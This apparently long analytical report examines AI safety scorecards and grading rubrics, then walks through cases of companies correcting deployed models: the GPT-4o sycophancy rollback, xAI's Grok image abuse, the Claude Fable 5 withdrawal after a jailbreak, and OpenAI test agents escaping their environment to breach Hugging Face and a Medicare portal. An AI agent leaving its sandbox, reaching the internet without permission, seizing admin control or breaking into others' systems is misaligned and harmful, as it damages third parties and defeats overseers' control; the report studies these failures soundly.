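Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, AI Lab Watch, graded developers on what they do to prevent disaster. If OpenAI had said publicly that its engineers rehearse removing faulty models, he could have considered that, but it could not have counted under Stanford's versioning indicator. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have assessed developers against a list of recommended practices. Three researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI have proposed a rubric for grading how likely a company is to keep its own promises.

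### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman (2025) worries that powerful future AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He listed actions companies could take to improve safety and collected public information on what they were doing. His scorecard covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek. Readers could click a cell to see the details behind a company's score.

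He grouped his criteria into categories and weighted both by how important he thought they were at the time. A company's percentage therefore depended on his judgement of how well the company did and how much each criterion and category mattered.

The deployment criteria in the scorecard's first version included keeping the most powerful models private or offering them through an API, or at least specifying a risk assessment result that would make the developer stop releasing weights. They also covered enforcement against misuse and checks on customers' identities, both of which can help with correction. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge suspect's account, for example, but missed the second account the suspect opened.

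Some readers objected that these criteria penalised open weights. A developer that released weights could meet the criterion on releasing them by naming a point at which it would stop doing so, but it would fail the others because nobody can consistently enforce rules on downloaded copies. One reader added that the measures weren't worthwhile for models that posed little risk. That complaint is reasonable for a measure of present danger, but a scorecard meant to measure correctability would have good reason to mark down open weights, since the developer can't recall them.

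In May 2025, Stein-Perlman replaced the scorecard with a new one. He says in *I made a new safety scorecard* that he redid the content from scratch. Its Planning category assessed whether companies plan for the possibility that dangerous capabilities appear soon and that safety turns out to be hard. Google DeepMind scored 26%, Anthropic 14% and Microsoft 1%, while the other four companies scored zero. These scores mainly measure preparation for future systems, so they are weak evidence of whether a company could withdraw a model it already offers. The scorecard also assessed whether companies share information about incidents, which is closer to correction.

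In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote of his percentages, "I don't feel great about the numbers," and added that he mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. When someone asked why the site then displayed so many numbers, the reply was that they were much better than nothing or any existing substitute.

Stein-Perlman also started a companion site that analysed companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. In the title of a June 2025 post on *AI Lab Watch*, he wrote that companies' reports on these tests "mostly don't support their claims". A grader who reads only safety frameworks could miss such problems, because a framework may promise careful testing, but checking whether the results justify the company's conclusion requires reading the test report. Stein-Perlman tentatively planned to examine safeguards in the same way. That would have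 been more useful for judging companies' capacity to correct deployed models, because safeguards can include monitoring and account bans.

Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. He gave no reason in his notice, but said he might return or hand the site to someone else. When he launched the project, he was already unsure whether he would keep spending most of his time on it or mostly drop it.

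A scorecard run by one person costs little to run and can be consistent, since the same person judges every company. But there are no other scorers to catch that person's mistakes, and the work ends if that person stops. AI Lab Watch's scores predate Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral pause commitment, so the site now shows scores for companies whose policies have since changed.

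### The Berkeley assessment

In April 2026, a Berkeley assessment compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta with high-priority risk management practices for general-purpose AI. The companies followed these practices to varying degrees, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The assessment called for stronger documentation and controls in several areas, including what companies do after deployment.

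That recommendation covers both weak documentation and weak controls. A company with weak documentation may still be good at correcting its models, but one with weak controls probably isn't. eWeek's summary gives no scores and doesn't identify which problem each company had, so readers can't use it to rank the four companies on correction.

The assessment probably builds on a guide that Berkeley researchers had already written for developers of general-purpose AI. The guide is a "standards profile", which adapts general risk management standards to one kind of technology. CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* lists eight authors for version 1.1, from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and the CITRIS Policy Lab.

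The researchers had earlier tested their guidance on older models from the same four companies that the 2026 assessment covered: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. As Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems* describes, they rated how well the developer had fulfilled each step in the guidance as High, Medium or Low, or as Unclear if they couldn't find enough information.

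The Unclear rating helps graders separate poor transparency from poor practice, which FLI has difficulty doing. Google DeepMind apparently left FLI's question on rollback blank. Under the Berkeley system, a grader with no other evidence could record the company's rollback ability as Unclear. SaferAI, by contrast, gives a score of 0% on a criterion that a company's framework does not address.

But the Unclear rating may also reward companies for withholding information. Suppose Tarn, the fictional company, is good at four recommended practices and bad at six. If it discloses all ten, it gets four High ratings and six Low. If it discloses only the four good ones, it gets four High and six Unclear, which looks better. A grader who left the Unclear ratings out of the average would give Tarn a perfect score. The rating works only if readers treat many Unclear ratings as a bad sign in themselves.

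The researchers noted two limits of their early test. They used only public information, and they applied the guidance after the fact, although they had written it for developers to use while building a model. An outsider using this method can compare a company's conduct with a recommended practice, which reading its safety framework alone would not allow, but can't see what the company keeps private. The 2026 assessment had the same limit if it also relied on public information.

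Customers may be able to find out more than FLI, which can only ask companies to answer a survey they are free to ignore. eWeek advises businesses to ask AI vendors for their incident response procedures and for information on post-deployment monitoring. A bank about to sign a large contract can insist on seeing a company's rollback procedure first. But the bank will probably have to keep the answer confidential, so other users won't benefit.

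### The Centre for the Governance of AI's rubric

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria for judging a company's safety framework. Two concern its effectiveness: whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, and whether it allows for uncertainty. Three concern adherence: how difficult the commitments are to meet, how likely the company is to comply with them, and whether the people responsible have the power to carry them out. The last two concern assurance: whether outsiders can understand the framework and whether they scrutinise it.

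None of the 21 indicators under the seven criteria mentions monitoring, rolling back or withdrawing a released model. But a grader can apply the nine indicators on adherence to any promise, including a promise to correct a model. Tarn has promised in its framework to maintain the ability to return to an earlier version. The right-hand column below shows what a grader could ask about this promise.

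| Criterion | Indicator | Question about Tarn's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Difficulty | Has any company replaced a model this widely used, this quickly? |
| Feasibility | Competence | Have Tarn's engineers carried out a rollback before? |
| Feasibility | Resources | Does Tarn pay for enough computers to run version 4 for everyone? |
| Compliance | Ownership | Who is responsible for ordering a rollback, and who for carrying it out? |
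| Compliance | Incentives | Would Tarn reward or punish someone who stopped a profitable model? |
| Compliance | Monitoring | Does Tarn hold drills, and can staff safely report that it skipped one? |
| Compliance | Oversight | Does someone outside the rollback team check its work? |
| Empowerment | Access to resources | Can the team get what it needs at night without waiting for approval? |
| Empowerment | Autonomy | Can the product team delay a rollback? |

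The compliance criterion concerns whether staff will follow the framework even when they find it a chore. "Monitoring" here has the unusual meaning of watching whether employees keep the company's commitments. Alaga and colleagues suggest performance targets, regular drills and protection for whistleblowers. They also think the people who oversee the framework should ideally be separate from those who implement it, to avoid conflicts of interest.

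The indicator on incentives is especially relevant to correction because a company loses money when it withdraws a model. The rubric recommends rewarding compliance and penalizing violations. Tarn could appoint an incident commander, draw up a duty roster and still pay the commander a bonus for keeping the service running. A grader who read only the framework would see the commander and the roster but probably not the bonus.

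The empowerment criterion covers a similar gap between rules and practice. Alaga and colleagues warn that bureaucracy can slow staff down when they need to act quickly, and that other teams with competing interests may interfere. A framework may give a team lead the right to shut down a model, but that right is much weaker if the head of product can overrule the decision.

Vague promises are easy to keep. If Tarn promised only to "consider appropriate action" after an incident, it would almost certainly comply, and would need few resources to do so. Such a promise should still score badly on the rubric's criteria for effectiveness and transparency. Stelling and colleagues found that vague commitments in real frameworks make it difficult to tell whether a company has kept its word.

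#### Six grades and no total

Graders give each of the seven criteria a letter from A to F, including E. An A means the company fully satisfies the criterion and could improve only marginally. A C means it satisfies the core aspects but has notable room for improvement, and an F means it fails completely. Each grade also reflects whether the company's effort matches the stakes. At C the effort is "just short of commensurate" with them, and at D it is "not commensurate". According to the paper, graders may find the middle grades hard to tell apart.

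Alaga and colleagues advise against combining the seven letters into one overall grade, because the criteria probably aren't equally important. They give the example of a framework with an F on both effectiveness criteria and an A on everything else. If an A is worth 5 points and an F is worth 0, its average is:

(5 × 5 + 2 × 0) / 7 = 25/7 ≈ 3.6

That is between a C (3) and a B (4), which seems too high for a framework that wouldn't keep anyone safe. A correction plan could also be graded too highly. Tarn might have trained staff, regular drills and a team lead with full authority, and roll back smoothly, but to a version 4 that recommends the same dangerous doses as version 5.

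For anyone who does want a total, the paper tentatively suggests multiplying the scores for the three categories:

(weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance)

Multiplying the scores solves the problem in this example, since a zero for effectiveness makes the total zero. But the weights in this formula don't change how companies compare. If a grader set the weight for effectiveness at 3 and the other two at 1, every company's total would triple and their order would stay the same. To make effectiveness count for more, the grader would have to raise its score to a power, for example by squaring it.

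#### Surveys, Delphi studies and audits

Alaga and colleagues describe three ways of using the rubric. The cheapest is probably a survey of independent experts, preferably more than 20, from governments, universities and civil society. The organisers would publish the average grade for each criterion and could also report how much the grades varied. FLI's index works similarly, but it has only seven reviewers and gives no figures on how much they disagreed.

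A Delphi study begins with the same survey. The participants then see the group's grades and an anonymous summary of the reasons for them, discuss them in a workshop, and may revise their own. The organisers would have grades from before the discussion, so they could measure how far the experts had agreed independently. SaferAI's paper reports no such measure. The drawbacks of a Delphi study are that workshops take time to arrange, busy experts may drop out, and participants may follow the most prominent person over someone with a better argument.

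Surveys and Delphi studies both require a lot of work from people with scarce expertise. If 20 experts graded the twelve companies that SaferAI scored on seven criteria each, they would assign 20 × 12 × 7 = 1,680 grades, more than twice as many as SaferAI's researchers assigned. Grading all 21 indicators separately would triple that to 5,040, and according to the paper, this will often take too much time.

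An audit would reveal the most about whether a company can correct a deployed model. Auditors could see confidential information, interview key staff, review financial documents, and visit the company's offices to run or watch safety tests. The paper describes audits as particularly useful for four of the seven criteria, including all three on adherence. An auditor at Tarn could read the incident commander's contract, ask the engineers what went wrong in the last drill, and watch them switch the service to version 4.

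Audits also take the most time and possibly cost the most money. They depend on the company's willingness to cooperate, and auditors would probably have to sign non-disclosure agreements, which could limit what they tell the public. Alaga and colleagues suggest that companies could commission the experts, so a company might choose its own auditors, and they also allow for internal audits. These options fit awkwardly with their view that companies should not "grade their own homework". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also argues for third-party assessment of leading companies' safety and security practices.

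Nobody appears to have published grades for real companies using the rubric. The paper's table of sample grades covers only five hypothetical frameworks. Four companies had published frameworks when the paper came out in September 2024, by the paper's count. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later listed twelve in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

Alaga and colleagues think that governments should ultimately decide whether these frameworks are adequate, with help from universities and civil society. A regulator with the legal power to inspect companies could watch a rollback drill without Tarn's permission and choose the date.

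## Two corrections the graders could see: GPT-4o in 2025 and Grok in 2026

An auditor who watched a company replace a model would learn how long each step took. Outsiders can learn some of this from a real correction if the company or its critics publish enough dates. Two such corrections happened before 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI) stopped collecting evidence for its latest index. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. In January 2026, xAI restricted its chatbot Grok after people used it to make sexualised images of women and children.

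### How the GPT-4o fault got through testing

OpenAI explained the fault in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* was brief, and Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called it "relatively thin". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with a timeline and an account of what had gone wrong in testing. Willison compared it to a good outage postmortem, the report that engineers write after a service fails.

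The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including for users' mental health. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, but OpenAI gave no estimate of how many the update had harmed.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and adjusting the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, had together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy.

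Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, where the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI decided that the users' reactions outweighed the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

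The A/B test and the new reward signal both relied partly on users' approval, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well on the test. Monitoring after release can fail for the same reason if it depends too heavily on ratings.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Its staff spent the next two days watching early usage, internal signals and user feedback. By Sunday, they could see that the model was not behaving as they had intended.

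Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the harm quickly. This interim step doesn't fit any of the usual measures for correcting a model, because it left the faulty version in service with all its functions.

OpenAI began the full rollback on Monday and says it took "around 24 hours". This is consistent with a post on Tuesday 29 April by its chief executive, Sam Altman. He wrote that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped it would finish for paying users later that day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

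OpenAI confirmed on 2 May that ChatGPT's GPT-4o traffic was going to the previous version. Neither of its posts describes any test, internal or external, of whether the restored version was free of the fault. That version had already been in public use, so a serious surprise was unlikely. But OpenAI was working on further fixes to the model's personality, which suggests it didn't think the old version fully solved the problem.

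OpenAI also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, add tests for sycophancy, and in some cases let volunteers try an update before release. It said it would announce even subtle updates, because it had not proactively announced this one and its release notes had said too little about the changes. Stanford's index later gave OpenAI and every other company a point for having a change log, but the indicator measures only whether a log exists, so it would not detect unannounced updates or release notes with too little detail.

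### Twenty-four hours and the survey's twelve

Carrying out the rollback alone took OpenAI twice as long as the 12 hours named in FLI's survey. About five days passed between the start of the release and the end of the rollback, and OpenAI spent more than half of that time releasing the update and working out that something was wrong.

There are good reasons to do a rollback slowly. OpenAI says it took 24 hours over this one to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. If a company moves everyone to another version at once and that version fails, everyone loses the service. Moving users in stages gives engineers a chance to stop. OpenAI also says its change to the system prompt had already dealt with much of the problem.

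The same pace would be much harder to defend if the update had been helping people make a pathogen, but in that case OpenAI might have moved faster or withdrawn the model altogether. OpenAI took 24 hours to roll back an update with a fault it considered serious but manageable, and its fastest possible rollback may be much quicker. It is therefore unclear from this episode whether OpenAI could have met FLI's limit.

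### The scale of the Grok images

In late 2025, a new Grok feature let people on X, Elon Musk's social media platform, alter photographs with a short written request. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes how users made real people, including children, appear undressed in photographs. Some of the images showed children in sexualised positions or suffering physical harm.

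AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports on a sample of about 20,000 images that Grok produced on X between 25 December and 1 January. Around half showed people in minimal clothing. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 81% of these showed people who presented as women, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The 2% figure is approximate because the researchers used Google's Gemini model to judge ages.

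The grading sheet from the Future of Life Institute cites two larger estimates. The first is that Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one 24-hour period, or about 160,000 in total. The second is that it produced about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, of which around 23,000 depicted children. At that rate, each day of delay in correcting the fault meant, on average, more than 1,600 additional sexualised images of children.

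### xAI's response

By 3 January, the Grok account had posted on X, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). This was the first sign that xAI had detected the problem, but it is weak evidence that anyone there had identified the fault or begun to fix it, because the account mostly posts text that the chatbot generates.

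On 4 January, X's safety account put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Banning accounts is a legitimate response to misuse, but it was poorly suited to a tool producing thousands of such images an hour for anyone who asked.

The capability restriction came ten days later. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, dates the announcement to Wednesday 14 January, while FLI gives 15 January, possibly because of time zones. The company said it had introduced technical measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. These measures applied worldwide.

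The restriction had a large effect on X. When AI Forensics took a new sample on 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% of the images showed people in minimal clothing, down from about half. These dates suggest that X had started restricting the feature before it announced the change.

AI Forensics and the magazine *Wired* found that people could use Grok's own website and app to make far more explicit images than Grok would produce on X. Nandkeolyar reports in *X still allows users to post sexualised images by Grok AI tool* that reporters at *The Guardian* also found that people could get around the new restrictions by making such images in the standalone app and then posting them publicly on X. AI Forensics was still reporting problematic images on the app and website on 20 January.

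xAI failed to apply the correction everywhere the model ran. A developer may struggle to do that when a cloud partner hosts a copy of the model, but xAI had much less excuse because the app and website were its own products.

| Step | GPT-4o, 2025 | Grok, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release finished | By 3 January, if the Grok account's post reflected what staff knew |
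| Decision | 27 and 28 April | Unknown; on 4 January the company was still blaming users |
| First change to the service | New system prompt, late on 27 April | Restriction on X, by about 14 January |
| Full correction | Rollback, from 28 to 29 April | Not achieved by 20 January |
| Confirmation | OpenAI's own statement | Outside tests, which found the restriction incomplete |

The evidence in the last row is stronger for Grok than for GPT-4o. Independent researchers and journalists checked xAI's correction and found it had worked in one place and failed in others. The public evidence on OpenAI's rollback comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

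### What regulators did

Regulators became involved before xAI announced its restriction. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January, demanded an explanation by 9 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. X announced the new measures two days later. The timing suggests that outside pressure played a part, although xAI may already have been working on the measures.

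The investigation covers whether X assessed the risks to British users before making significant changes to its service, and whether it removes illegal content quickly. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom can order a company to take specific steps and can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to have internet providers block the site in Britain.

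Indonesia and Malaysia acted more directly by blocking access to Grok, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. For users there, this was much like a withdrawal, except that governments imposed it. The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports that the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. That order did not require any change to the model.

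The slower legal processes lasted most of the year. In March, three teenagers brought a class action against xAI, alleging that Grok had used photographs of them to produce child sexual abuse material. Ofcom (2026) published an update in mid-October, nine months after opening its investigation. In December, an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Mejor Informado's *UE prohíbe deepfakes sexuales sin consentimiento y regula apps* attributes the ban to the outcry over Grok. The Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to stop such tools from spreading through their services.

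Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law or better enforcement of its existing ones, and treats the Commission's investigation of the Grok scandal as a test of that question. Either way, an investigation that takes months can punish a slow correction and may discourage another, but it can't substitute for the developer correcting its model within hours.

### How FLI recorded the two events

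The Future of Life Institute's grading sheet gives a fairly full account of the Grok case. It describes the scale of the harm, quotes the statement blaming users, and reports the restriction and the *Guardian*'s finding that people could get around it. It omits AI Forensics' measurements, so reviewers could learn from the sheet that the fix was incomplete, but not that the share of such images on X had fallen by more than four-fifths.

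The sheet covers the GPT-4o rollback in much less detail. It doesn't list the sycophantic update among OpenAI's incidents, and it mentions the rollback only in a passage taken from OpenAI's survey answer, as an example of a control that OpenAI had "successfully utilized". It cites only OpenAI's first post, which doesn't state how long the rollback took. A reviewer who relied on the sheet would have learned that the correction succeeded, but not that it was needed because OpenAI had missed warnings, or that it took longer than the survey's own limit.

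FLI's summary of the reviewers' comments on Current Harms is mostly about the harm. For xAI, it quotes criticism of the "mass generation of CSAM" (child sexual abuse material) and of people using Grok to "nudify" others, including minors. For OpenAI, it discusses the suicide of a teenage user. It mentions neither the GPT-4o rollback nor the restriction on Grok. One reviewer did raise sycophancy in another domain, Existential Safety, but as an objection to relying on alignment research, arguing that some of the worst harms so far came from models that went along with their users too readily.

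The grades changed little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* gave xAI an F for Current Harms in December 2025, before the images caused an international outcry. xAI got another F, the lowest possible grade, in Summer 2026. OpenAI rose from a C- to a C.

xAI's overall score did fall, from 1.17 to 0.65, but Current Harms can explain only a small part of this. An F covers scores from 0 to just under 0.7, assuming that FLI rounds domain scores down as it appears to round overall ones. Even if xAI had dropped from the top of that range to the bottom, its overall score would have lost less than 0.7/6, or about 0.12 points. That is less than a quarter of the 0.52 points it lost. Most of the fall came from lower grades elsewhere, such as Governance, where xAI went from a D to an F, and Information Sharing, where it went from a C to a D.

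### Why SaferAI's scores could not register either event

SaferAI scores safety frameworks, and neither company's framework changed in response to these events. OpenAI last updated its framework on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began releasing the faulty GPT-4o update. xAI's framework dates from 20 August 2025, more than four months before the Grok images. Both versions were still current when FLI collected its evidence in 2026. A scorer who reread them after the events would have had no reason to change the scores.

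OpenAI's second post helps explain why its framework stayed the same. The company already had extensive tests for the severe risks its framework covers, but its process for reviewing a model's general behaviour was "less robust and formalized". It made its improvements to that review process, which SaferAI doesn't grade.

xAI's framework shows how little a written option may affect what a company does. Although it allows for a shutdown, xAI kept Grok's app and website running while they were still producing sexualised images of real people. It didn't break a promise by doing so, because the framework left it free to choose and is mainly about catastrophes.

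### Two cases as a test of validity

OpenAI corrected its model faster and more completely than xAI did. FLI's grades for Current Harms and SaferAI's overall scores (33% for OpenAI and 16% for xAI) also rank OpenAI higher, but SaferAI's scores for escalation procedures rank xAI higher. With only two companies to rank, a score unrelated to correctability would still match the order of their corrections half the time.

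FLI's Summer 2026 grades are also a poor test because reviewers had read about both events before grading. The Winter 2025 grade for xAI is a fairer test because it came before the Grok incident. But the domain then had no indicator for incidents and consisted of safety benchmarks and items such as watermarking and privacy. The F may have been a sensible warning that xAI's products would do harm, but it did not measure how xAI would respond.

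The two faults were also very different. Many users disliked the sycophantic update, and OpenAI had an earlier version ready, so correcting the fault was also good for business. xAI was restricting a heavily used feature, and it had marketed a "Spicy Mode" for Grok. Its slow and partial response may have reflected unwillingness more than inability. To distinguish willingness from ability, a grader would need to see how OpenAI handles a harmful feature that its users want to keep, or how xAI handles a fault that its users complain about.

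Both cases are also famous, which makes them unrepresentative. Graders may never record a fault that a company quietly repairs within an hour, or one that the company never notices.

The Grok case alone shows that a middling or better score for written escalation procedures doesn't guarantee a complete correction. The GPT-4o case shows that a company can carry out a real rollback that would fail FLI's 12-hour limit. Showing that a scorecard ranks companies correctly takes many more cases. The chance of scores correctly predicting the order in five independent comparisons between pairs of companies by luck is 1/2⁵, or about 3%. FLI's incident record allows only one such comparison, between OpenAI and xAI.

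## Corrections made after the Summer 2026 grades were set

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Nine days later, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a newly launched model. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser, broke into other organisations' systems. FLI mentions the withdrawal in the introduction to its July report, so some reviewers may have known of it, but it was not part of the evidence they graded.

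| Event in 2026 | Occurred | Detected | Developer acted | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness in Claude Fable 5 | Model launched 9 June | By 12 June, by Amazon researchers | Withdrew the model 12 June, restored it from 1 July | 12 June |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July, traced to Hugging Face 20 July | 19–29 July | Hugging Face told 20 July, public told 21 July |
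| OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal | 18 June in the US, 19 June in Australia | By 12 August | — | Australian agency told 10 September |
| OpenAI agents' posts on a German wiki | By June | — | — | 5 September, a day after outside researchers reported it |
| Anthropic's evaluation breaches | From April | — | — | 30 July |
| Google's evaluation breaches | May | — | — | Confirmed in September |

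Only the first row involves a model that the public was using, so only that case tests correctability directly. The other models were in training or testing, where a company can stop a model without cutting off customers. Those cases are still useful indirect evidence, because a company may rely on the same security staff and managers when a public product fails.

The dates for Anthropic's and Google's breaches give only the total delay, roughly three to five months. They don't show how much of that time passed before each company noticed its breach, which would point to a monitoring problem, and how much passed between noticing it and telling anyone.

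### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. DW describes Fable 5 as widely available to the public and Mythos 5 as mostly restricted to vetted organisations. Researchers at Amazon then reported a jailbreak that bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in hacking. The US government imposed export controls after learning of the report, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026).

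Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement about the order. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June and gave no specific details of the government's concern. It required Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

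The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic announced it had disabled access on the day of the order. Even by California time, the announcement would have come less than ten hours after the order. *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*, an article on the small Russian technology site The Geek, gives the government's deadline as 90 minutes, but this figure needs better confirmation.

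FLI's survey has a box for companies that can roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours. Anthropic did not tick it, yet appears to have withdrawn a model worldwide in less time. Withdrawal is easier than a rollback in one respect, because the company doesn't need enough computers to run an older model for everyone. The announcement also doesn't show when the last copy stopped answering requests on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, which offered the model too.

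The withdrawal was also easier because Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers could have built products that depended on it. O'Brien and colleagues made the same point about Tay and Galactica. A similar order a year after launch would have been a harder test.

The episode provides much less evidence about the other steps of a correction, because outsiders found the weakness and the government decided what to do about it. Anthropic disagreed, saying that other leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws, and that companies would find it extremely difficult to release advanced models at all if every isolated jailbreak led to a withdrawal. The argument has some merit, since no advanced model resists every jailbreak. But a company losing revenue would be expected to make it, and Anthropic's objection suggests that it would not have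 withdrawn the model voluntarily.

The eventual repair supports Anthropic's view that a milder measure was possible. The company left the model unchanged and added a classifier, a separate system that screens requests. When it recognises a prompt linked to the jailbreak, it blocks the request and passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this stops the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of test cases. The repair amounts to a capability restriction with a fallback model, and it affects far fewer users than a withdrawal.

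Anthropic restored access in stages. OECD's *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) lists a 26 June report that the government had allowed some American companies to use Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, 19 days after the order, but was still being restored to the cloud services. Mythos 5 remained limited to vetted American organisations. The Geek, citing Politico, reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to do more to identify risks, to cooperate on new releases and to report malicious activity.

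Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. With reliable nationality checks, Anthropic might have kept Fable 5 running for American customers. The first version of AI Lab Watch gave companies credit for identity checks, but counted them as a safeguard against misuse.

### Missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack

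In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. An internal research model did most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers commercially, took part with its usual safeguards reduced for the test.

OpenAI's technical report gives unusually exact times for the response. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found evidence linking the agents to the attack and told Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

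By then, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. The alert on 19 July was about activity inside OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had not been active in those systems after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken even longer to notice.

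OpenAI also had earlier warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents using an unapproved message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the cybersecurity test. They linked it to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, staff investigating an outage found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal system. They took it offline, repaired it and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were back on the internet.

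People at OpenAI therefore noticed parts of the problem more than six weeks before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the missed warnings, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for security professionals, points to gaps in governance as well as monitoring. The 27 June decision resembles OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge suspect, where staff also raised an alarm that others reportedly chose not to act on.

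OpenAI also had trouble finding every copy of the model. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything using the internal model's family was shut down, but they later found another saved version still running. They shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. A developer that can lose track of a copy in its own research environment may find it harder to track copies that cloud partners run for the public.

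OpenAI has since been building a system that ends a test automatically if staff don't answer an alert, and a tool for halting tests across the company. It is also specifying who may pause a model and which signs of trouble must go to senior staff. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had already studied that incident closely, so this claim is weaker evidence than detecting an unfamiliar incident would be.

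OpenAI argues that its public products are better protected. In its own tests, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI also checked records of the incident with an automatic review system that it uses in its products, and the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. These results are a good reason not to treat the July attack as a failed correction of ChatGPT, but no outsider appears to have confirmed them.

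Outsiders also cannot confirm much of the timeline. At OpenAI's request, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The three earlier warnings came before that week, and the alert and shutdown came after it. The review may be excellent on what the agents did, but its scope excluded nearly everything relevant to how OpenAI detected and stopped them.

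### Three months to tell Australia

On 18 June (19 June in Canberra), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or personal information.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Measured in Australian dates, the delay was:

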